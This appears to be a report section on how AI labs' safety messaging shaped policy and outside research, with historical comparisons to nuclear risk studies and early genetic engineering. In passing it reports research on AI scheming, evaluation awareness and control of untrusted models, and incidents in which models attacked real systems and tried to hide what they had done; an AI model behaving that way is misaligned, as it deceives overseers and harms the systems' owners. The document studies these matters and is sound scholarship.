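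The link between message and response is clearest in October, when officials announced the reporting requirement within about a day of Anthropic's disclosure and gave the disclosure as their reason. However, the disclosure described events that had already happened, and the labs had published several such reports in the preceding weeks. The broad warnings of September led to no comparable rule.

These episodes suggest that officials act faster on specific incidents and abilities than on general predictions. But the episodes are famous because officials reacted to them, and a warning that everybody ignored would leave little record. A fairer test would be to list every warning the labs published over several years and record what governments did after each one, if anything.

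Researchers would also need better records. The bank meeting of 7 April produced no written record or public statement, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Most accounts of what moved Bessent and Vance come from anonymous sources, and both Anthropic and the administration have reasons to say they saw the danger early. Anyone can request the Treasury's emails and calendars under freedom-of-information law, but White House records stay closed to such requests until five years after a president leaves office. Drafts of the executive order may therefore not become public before 2034.

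## Effects on what safety researchers study

Researchers leave a better public record than the White House does because they publish much of their work. Anyone can count the papers on a subject before and after a lab drew attention to it, but a change in the count could have causes other than the lab's messaging.

### How a lab can change a researcher's plans

The names and categories a lab gives to safety problems can become standard, even among its critics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) criticise AI safety research for ignoring racism, but they sorted that research into topics adapted partly from an agenda by Anthropic's alignment team. This was reasonable, because they wanted to judge the field by its own definition.

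But research agendas often come from both labs and outside researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved questions about how neural networks work inside. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write it, as did people at MIT, Harvard and several nonprofits. A student who picks a thesis topic from the list is therefore drawing on the priorities of academic and nonprofit researchers as well as those of labs.

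Labs also offer researchers money and access. *After the Award* (2026), which is about academics' access to advanced AI, cites Anthropic and OpenAI programmes for outside researchers. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which is about how funding shapes the use of AI in science, discloses that its authors received OpenAI research credits "of the type analyzed in this paper".

Hiring may affect what safety researchers study more than any of these factors. In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that the average computer science PhD stipend was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A student who hopes for such a salary has good reason to learn the skills that labs advertise for. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

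What a lab doesn't publish can also shape research, because outsiders build on the work its staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this discouraged people from starting some projects. This is only one anonymous account, but counting published papers would not reveal the effect it describes.

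### Where the field's priorities came from

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies how people in the field come to share priorities. It examines web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and concludes that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

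In their account, much of the field's authority came from outside the labs. A community concerned with existential risk had been growing since the early 2000s, and its members later took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Philanthropists paid for much of this growth. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave the community a large amount of money, and the community survived FTX's bankruptcy.

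This makes a lab's influence harder to isolate. If Anthropic and an outside nonprofit study the same problem, the nonprofit may have copied Anthropic, or people at both may have read the same forum ten years earlier. De and colleagues conclude from the study that the field's "deference to corporate interests" may limit its rigour and its relevance to society.

Ahmed and colleagues aimed to describe one community in detail and did not examine similar ones in depth. Their study therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than a field such as economics, which also has its own conferences, prizes and career ladders.

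The first reaction from inside the field was fairly superficial. Someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, which is popular with safety researchers, and the comments were about the long paragraphs. But people in the field have since made similar criticisms. Transformer, whose main funder is the large AI safety grantmaker Coefficient Giving, described the AI safety community as small and homogeneous, with ideas that don't get enough scrutiny. It cited a 2025 paper warning that research on "scheming" by AI models could repeat the mistakes of scientists who thought they had taught apes language.

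The usual defence of publishing online first is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Avoiding that delay is a good reason to publish this way, but a weaker reason to consult only people who already agree.

### What labs and universities publish

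*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the study credited OpenAI with half of the paper and half of its citations.

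Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. But other researchers cited the companies' papers an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The companies' lead in citations came mainly from work on alignment and testing, while ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' work.

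Citations are an imperfect measure of influence on other people's research plans. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, but many of these probably come from researchers who were just naming the model they used. The data also understate OpenAI's reach because they leave out its paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, equal to almost three-quarters of the total recorded for the company.

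Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects that matter once a product is in use. The percentages below are each subject's share of all the generative AI papers from that group.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
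| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, such as invented answers | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues write that the companies "severely neglect" such risks, and attribute this to commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk. The problem seems more general, because universities also devoted very little of their work to these subjects (6% in total, compared with 4% for the companies). The companies devoted twice as large a share of their work to accuracy as the universities did. The search also excluded system cards, some of which discuss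 persuasion.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites AI companies' focus on alignment and testing as evidence that industry's dominance has already affected what safety researchers study. But that focus is evidence only about the companies' own research. Academics kept working on bias after the companies' interest in it had waned, so they did not simply follow the labs.

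Company money may affect whose work gets noticed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that AI papers funded by big technology companies receive more citations and are more insular in what they cite. Companies may also be good at picking teams that would have been cited often anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

### What reaches the main conferences

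Silva and Oduro's count is broader and more recent, though it doesn't separate lab authors from outsiders. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. The fastest growth was between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580.

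The labs' warnings in 2023 may have drawn researchers in, but the launch of ChatGPT, which gave thousands of academics a powerful model to test, explains that timing equally well.

Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. The labs' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only 14 of the papers were on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrusted models and one on biological risk.

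Silva and Oduro argue that the labs' frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and that evaluations affect which research can get funding. Their own figures don't fit this well, because they show only one paper on biological risk, and a field that took its subjects from the frameworks would have produced more. Some of the missing work appears in system cards and government reports, and researchers have good reason not to publish details of how to test for a bioweapon. But the labs' most prominent warnings haven't become the main subject of conference papers.

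Lack of interest among experts probably isn't the reason. In *Expert Survey* (2025), tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers received an average importance rating of 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, though only three people rated that area.

Silva and Oduro found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because they classed most work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, however classified, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Most labs' frameworks have no threshold for discrimination either, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

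The labs may have reinforced the boundary around what counts as safety research, but they didn't draw it alone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field don't think or talk as if all research aimed at reducing harm from AI were safety research.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Researchers can also influence labs' messages by creating the tests whose scores labs report. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A lab could therefore build a larger model, get a higher safety score and present a general gain in ability as progress on safety.

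Suppose the correlation between a safety score and general ability is 0.9. Ability then accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9²), which leaves 19% for everything else, including any work labs did specifically on safety. To judge that work, a reader would have to compare models of similar ability.

A benchmark that correlates strongly with general capabilities can still measure a real safety problem. A more capable model may well give less dangerous medical advice, for example. But if a problem shrinks whenever models improve, a safety researcher would probably do more good by working on something else. Ren and colleagues wanted the field to define its goals so that progress on them could be distinguished from general progress.

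Published safety results describe models that labs have long since overtaken, and the field still relies mainly on scores. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count used automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers introducing safety benchmarks for language models had fewer citations on average than other papers on language model safety, so benchmarks may steer academics less than critics fear. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a newer problem for benchmark scores.

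### Interpretability, 2020 to 2026

Interpretability is a good test case because labs promoted it heavily and then publicly changed their approach. Based on Silva and Oduro's percentages, conferences accepted about 19 interpretability papers in 2020 and 417 in 2025. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5% over that period, but its share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 2.1%.

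In April 2025 Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay arguing that a way to look inside models might let developers block every "jailbreak", or trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The essay can't explain most of the growth in interpretability papers, because about 344 of the 761 came out before 2025 and researchers had submitted many of the 2025 papers before the essay appeared.

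Anthropic's earlier enthusiasm may have played a larger part. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers", an explanation that involves funding as well as messaging. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the field, gave more mundane reasons, such as students needing advisors and funders needing grant recipients.

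On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving practical safety problems. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced his thinking.

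This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the person who changed his plans named the work that affected him. But he was responding to an experimental result, and he worked at a rival lab with its own models and computers. An academic who read the same paper might have been unable to act on it.

Anthropic followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had shifted from trying to understand networks fully to doing work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Another was the need to investigate incidents in which models had attacked real systems or tried to hide what they had done.

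It is too early to see whether this announcement changed outside research. Even later, comparing research from before and after it will not reveal much, because Anthropic had already been shifting for a year and Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift in that time. Outside researchers may also move towards monitoring without being influenced by the announcement, since they can observe the reason Lindsey gives in the models themselves.

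A useful study would compare the number of papers on full reverse-engineering with the number on monitoring from 2024 to 2028, excluding papers with lab authors or lab funding. It would also track papers on a related subject that the labs hadn't mentioned, to account for growth in the field as a whole.

Researchers can take up a specific tool much faster than a new agenda. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations by measuring how small changes there affect what comes later. Someone then posted an improvement, the R-lens, on LessWrong. By October, a project in Anthropic's own fellowship programme had incorporated the R-lens into a third version (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Anthropic published free code and an online demonstration, which probably did more to encourage further work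 than an essay would have.

Outsiders also influence labs. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the start-up Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI and was now at Goodfire.

### Whether researchers trust what labs say

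No published survey seems to have asked safety researchers directly how much they believe labs' claims. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. One interviewee doubted evidence from labs because of the labs' business incentives, but the survey was about the value of research on human subjects.

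The study's results help explain why so few safety papers study people. Respondents mostly blamed a lack of time, money and access to participants, and technical researchers tended to value such work less. These obstacles would exist even if the labs had published nothing about safety.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published or for which more than half of the authors were company employees. Bengio and colleagues evidently considered the labs' work too important to leave out and thought readers should know where it came from.

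### Money, access and other explanations

Each rival explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern in outside research, so better data could help to separate them.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's words | Outsiders change topic after an announcement, even without lab money or access | Untested |
| Grants | Mostly grant recipients change topic | Coefficient Giving has given over $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, but nobody has compared recipients with others |
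| Computing power and access | Outsiders avoid topics that need large models or user data, whatever labs say | Universities also publish little on products in use |
| Hiring | Students change topic more than established professors | Many more people apply for training, but nobody has compared the two groups |
| Real importance | Independent groups reach the same topic separately | Google DeepMind and Anthropic both turned to practical interpretability, though they read each other's work |

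The evidence is strongest for access as an influence on what researchers study. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies can see how millions of people use their products, so academics studying persuasion in real conversations have to rely on whatever logs become public. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that groups without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. Those groups can still study smaller models, and their limited computing power may be one reason they do.

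Industry funding can change what a field studies without changing what any researcher believes. A company can fund people who already pursue research it likes, and they will then publish more and train more students. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that sustained industry funding and collaboration went to a small number of academics. If AI companies behave similarly, a survey of researchers' beliefs could find no effect even while the published literature moved steadily towards the companies' interests. Policy experts' worry about academic capture covers this case as well as outright persuasion.

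Researchers may study a topic that a lab has publicized because the lab's findings are important. This explanation is the hardest to separate from the lab's influence, since labs often see a problem first. A researcher who starts studying evaluation awareness after reading a system card is following the lab's lead but also responding to evidence.

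## Nuclear power: promotion, risk studies and what regulators believed

AI labs sometimes cite nuclear power as a model of careful monitoring. For nuclear power, unlike for the labs, historians have the memos, meeting notes and unpublished drafts behind the public reassurances. Government officials wrote many of those reassurances, so the records show what the officials believed and how hard they found it to change their minds.

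### Selling the peaceful atom

In his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear materials for peaceful uses. On Labor Day 1954 he waved a "magic wand" on television to signal a radio-controlled bulldozer to start work on the first US commercial nuclear plant, according to SourceWatch's *Spinning the Bomb*, a critical account of nuclear publicity. Ten days later Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1957 Walt Disney's television programme broadcast *Our Friend the Atom*, which portrayed atomic energy as a genie who grants three wishes.

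Historians still disagree about whether Strauss meant nuclear fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret, or ordinary nuclear plants. The campaign also had a political purpose. Robert Duffy, a political scientist quoted in Colorado State University's *America's Nuclear Nightmare*, says the government wanted to show that "something good could come out of splitting the atom" and pressed the industry to build quickly.

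### An agency that promoted what it regulated

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how this worked in practice. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

In 1957 a national laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC said such an accident was extremely unlikely, with a chance of perhaps one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the real figure. The laboratory updated the estimate in the mid-1960s, but the AEC did not publish the update. The results were worse because reactors had become larger. A contractor with little data could say only that a major accident would happen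 no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year with 1,000 reactors.

Confidence in safety also affected research. In 1966 experts realised that the melted core of a large reactor might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment building. The industry proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that no core would melt, and an AEC task force agreed. The AEC then moved its safety research from molten cores to tests of emergency cooling, and so cut back the work that would have been most useful if the industry was wrong. An industry association argued that nobody needed to study extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

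But AEC officials did not believe everything companies told them. General Electric put the chance of one type of accident, in which a reactor fails to shut down after a routine disturbance, at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense". Experts in three countries put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

Writers disagree about how far the AEC's two jobs corrupted its judgement. J. Samuel Walker, Wellock's predecessor at the NRC, described regulators who took safety seriously but lost the public's trust. Daniel Ford, a campaigner who obtained many of the AEC's files, argued in *The Cult of the Atom* that officials hid problems they knew about. Wellock's evidence partly supports both accounts.

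### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1972 the AEC had lost an important environmental court case, and critics were demanding the unpublished update. The agency hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of serious accidents. Tom Murley, an AEC staff member, kept a notebook of the discussions that followed.

The people who commissioned the study wanted different things from it. The AEC's general manager hoped it would "bury" the 1957 report. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, wanted a better tool for regulators. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, feared another embarrassment and said of the planned work on consequences, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Before Rasmussen had any results, Ramey also added a section to the plan comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones such as car and air travel,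 and this became the executive summary. In September 1973, almost a year before he published a draft, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

The AEC used the study before it was finished. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to explain why its environmental reviews ignored the worst accidents, and the AEC responded by adding a statement that Rasmussen's study would deal with them.

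The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gives the probability of the accident that branch describes.

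For example, the team put the chance that a turbine would throw out large fragments at 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance that a fragment would hit the containment wall at 0.24, and the chance that it would go through at 0.5:

0.0001 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.000012

This is about 1 in 83,000 a year. A second wall protected the reactor's cooling system, so the team treated the danger as negligible. For accidents that released radioactivity, the team combined the size of the release with weather records and census data.

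The team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980, that meant 1 in 200 a year, or about 14% over 30 years. It expected most core melts to kill nobody. It put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at 1 in a million a year. The summary gave the same chance for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city. For someone who lived near a plant, the summary put the risk of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

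The new study estimated at most 3,300 immediate deaths, almost the same as the 1957 estimate of 3,400. It was reassuring mainly because it gave that outcome a probability of one in a billion, which nobody could check against experience.

### What the summary left out

The summary's charts of "fatalities" counted only people who would die within about a year of an accident, as a footnote explained. They left out deaths from cancers that radiation can cause decades later. The main report gave figures for both. The last column below multiplies the yearly cancer deaths by 30 because the team expected them to continue from about 10 to 40 years after the accident.

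| Chance per reactor per year | Early deaths | Cancer deaths per year | Cancer deaths over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 30 |
| 1 in 1 million | Under 1 | 170 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | 13,800 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | 25,800 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | 45,000 |

(The team calculated each type of death separately, so the figures in a row need not come from the same accident.)

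The summary reported early deaths down to the one-in-a-billion row, but cancer deaths only down to the one-in-a-million row, where the figure was 170 a year. A reader comparing the two figures would think cancer was a minor part of the danger, but the main report implied about 14 times as many cancer deaths as early deaths in the worst case.

The averages show the same problem. According to the main report, each year of operating 100 reactors would cause an average of 0.003 early deaths and about 2 cancer deaths (0.07 a year for 30 years). The famous figure of 1 in 5 billion includes only the early deaths.

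An honest chart would have included cancer, and its comparison with other hazards would still have supported the summary's main conclusion, provided that the probabilities were right. Two deaths a year among more than 200 million Americans is an annual risk of about 1 in 100 million per person, far below the 1 in 2 million for lightning.

The main report gave several reasons to doubt the risk estimates, but the summary left them out. The team had found the plants' earthquake design "deficient in some areas", had no convincing way to estimate the chance of sabotage, and was using failure data that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The summary also didn't mention that the report's estimate for a core melt was higher than the one in a million that experts had often quoted.

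The NRC's press release simplified the findings further. According to the summary, other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The press release dropped the qualifier about large numbers of deaths and described nuclear plants as 10,000 times less likely to "produce fatal accidents".

### The Lewis review

The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff had asked for better evidence early on, and their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) suggested improvements to the draft's explanations and justifications. Representative Morris Udall later wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. They included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who was sceptical of the method, and Walter Loewenstein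 of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called Rasmussen's study a "conscientious and honest effort" and thought its basic method sound. But they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that it understated the uncertainty. Lewis repeated this distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The uncertainty matters in practice because 100 reactors would have a core melt about every 20 years if one were ten times as likely as Rasmussen's team thought, but only every 2,000 years if it were a tenth as likely.

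One reason for the uncertainty was that a single event can disable several systems at once. Suppose two cooling systems each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in an earthquake. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but 1 in 100 if the same shaking always breaks both. In such cases, Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two extremes, here 1 in 1,000. Lewis and colleagues called this method incorrect. They also listed errors that instead overstated the risk, such as giving operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency.

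The reviewers were harshest about the summary and the team's response to criticism. They called the summary a "poor description" of the report, written for the public in a "generally soothing tone". The team had ignored several critics of the draft who asked it to label the charts "early fatalities". It had also assured critics that radioactive groundwater would leave a river well within the legal limit for strontium, but the reviewers used the study's own numbers and got ten times the limit.

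Ford told the reviewers that the team had dishonestly avoided evidence of poor quality control at nuclear plants. The reviewers concluded overall that the team had been honest, which suggests that most of them did not accept this, though von Hippel dissociated himself from the section on Ford's allegation.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. In the statement, which NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commissioners accepted that the summary could give readers misplaced confidence in the estimates and too favourable a view of nuclear risk. They no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. They told staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study and to find out how far licensing decisions had relied on it.

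By then the summary had been circulating for more than three years. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) reported that people had quoted it extensively to argue that reactors were extremely safe, and cited an autumn 1978 article by Rasmussen himself as an example. Congress had also renewed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents, two months after the final report came out. The AEC had started the study partly to inform that decision. The timing makes some influence plausible, but Congress had renewed the law before without such a study.

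### Three Mile Island and the industry's defence

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as major sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. Officials had endorsed the reassuring summary and made too little use of the warnings in the main report.

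American reactors had run for several hundred years in total by then. If the total was 400 years, the study's estimate implies a 2% chance of a core melt in that time. One accident is some evidence, though not proof, that the estimate was too low. The plant released little radioactivity, which fits the team's prediction that most core melts would do little harm to the public.

EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's numbers were "most likely quite pessimistic" and could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 at most. Even at four times the study's probability, the chance of a core melt in 400 years of operation would have been about 8%. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) argues that plant risk studies still rest on favourable assumptions, for instance that reactor vessels cannot fail and that workers make fewer mistakes than they do.

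Supporters of nuclear power had a better argument about fairness. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *Nuclear Power*, points out that nobody worried about air pollution when companies built the first large coal plants. A regulator choosing between nuclear and coal needs to know the risks of both, and Lewis and colleagues themselves recommended risk studies of other ways to generate electricity. Comparing risks was reasonable, but Rasmussen's team compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with the very uncertain risk of a reactor accident.

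The study's reputation recovered after Three Mile Island because its method had pointed to the right kinds of accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later described the study as the first full use of such techniques, which now play a major role in the agency's work. When the agency drafted an updated study in 1989, it arranged an outside peer review.

The study failed as publicity. Congress abolished the AEC before the final version appeared, and Wellock writes that calculations of risk and benefit still did not persuade the public. In the 1980s, Cohen and Lichter observed in *Nuclear Power* that most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy as public opposition grew, and they stressed the influence of activists and the mass media. Other writers give more weight to rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand, which had led utilities to cancel plants before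 the accident.

### Changing frames and public opinion

The best-known study of nuclear power in the media is by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989). They examined television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onwards and identified seven frames, which they called packages.

| Frame | What it suggests about nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Progress | A growing, modern society needs it |
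| Energy independence | It frees the country from foreign oil |
| Soft paths | Conservation and small-scale renewable energy offer a better way to live |
| Public accountability | The companies that profit from it don't answer to the public |
| Not cost-effective | It is a bad investment |
| Runaway | People have started something they can't control |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but the price will be terrible |

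Until the 1970s, the media framed nuclear power almost entirely as progress. When part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, national media paid little attention. After Three Mile Island, the main frames became accountability and runaway technology, according to an account quoted in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, and *Time* magazine put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Framing probably explains part of the difference in coverage between the two accidents. But Three Mile Island was also more frightening, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave.

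Gamson and Modigliani used the history of how the media framed nuclear power to interpret four patterns in opinion surveys. Support was already falling before Three Mile Island. It recovered somewhat after bursts of bad publicity ended. People were more willing to support nuclear power in general than a plant in their own community. The relationship between age and support had also changed since 1950.

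The early decline is the most informative of these patterns because it means the accident can't be the whole explanation. Critical frames had entered the news several years earlier, along with organised opposition and higher costs. Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems for making sense of nuclear power, and did not measure how much one changed the other. Their evidence fits the view that the 1950s campaign influenced coverage for two decades, but it can't show how much of the early support for nuclear power came from the campaign.

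### Japan's safety myth

In Japan, assurances about nuclear safety also constrained the people who gave them. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the plant. Part of the explanation was the "safety myth", the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan.

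| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Promise | Utilities and officials assured towns that the plants were safe, to win their consent |
| Endorsement | Regulators approved the plants, and the government defended its approvals in court |
| New evidence | Other countries strengthened their protection against severe accidents, and by 2006 regulators and TEPCO knew that a large tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima |
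| Contradiction | A new safeguard would have implied that the plants had not been safe enough before, which could have helped opponents in court or led towns to demand a shutdown |
| Resistance | Utilities lobbied against binding rules, and regulators left precautions against severe accidents largely to the companies |
| Disaster | The tsunami cut off the power, and three reactor cores melted |

Regulators faced much the same obstacle as the utilities, because ordering a major improvement would have meant admitting that the earlier approval was inadequate. The commission found that regulators had told utilities they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and had then asked the utilities to write the justification for this.

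In October 2012, TEPCO's reform task force acknowledged that the company had feared new precautions would worry local residents, strengthen lawsuits and lead to shutdowns.

Sea walls and shutdowns are expensive, so cost could explain the resistance to them, whatever a company had promised. But utilities and regulators also resisted measures that cost relatively little, and fear of contradicting earlier assurances explains two of those decisions better than cost does. In 2010 Niigata prefecture planned an emergency drill in which an earthquake caused a nuclear accident. According to the journalist Yoichi Funabashi and the scientist Koichi Kitazawa, who led a separate private inquiry, the national regulator warned that this would cause "unnecessary anxiety and misunderstanding", so the prefecture based the drill on heavy snow instead. A former president of the University of Tokyo told *The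 New York Times* in 2011 that plant operators had turned down emergency robots because having them would frighten people.

Kurokawa blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected that this excused the individuals who made the decisions. American history supports Curtis. Few people would call the United States deferential, but the AEC kept its accident estimates of the mid-1960s from the public until 1973, and one of its commissioners opposed studying consequences if the results showed a single death.

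## Genetic engineering: how scientists and companies changed the view of risk

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some of them began the debate over genetic engineering by warning of the danger and asking for a worldwide pause in the research. A few years later, several of the same people were telling legislators that the danger had been overstated. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a regulator's account. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research and also wrote its safety rules, a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

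### From a moratorium to federal rules

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that part of his work. By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

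Berg led the resulting committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. Some scientists gave up work they had already started. The Academy's reviewers improved the message, which in early drafts had given the impression that the signers were sacrificing themselves. The final version called on all scientists to join in.

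The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume. Berg chose the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the meeting did not formally discuss it.

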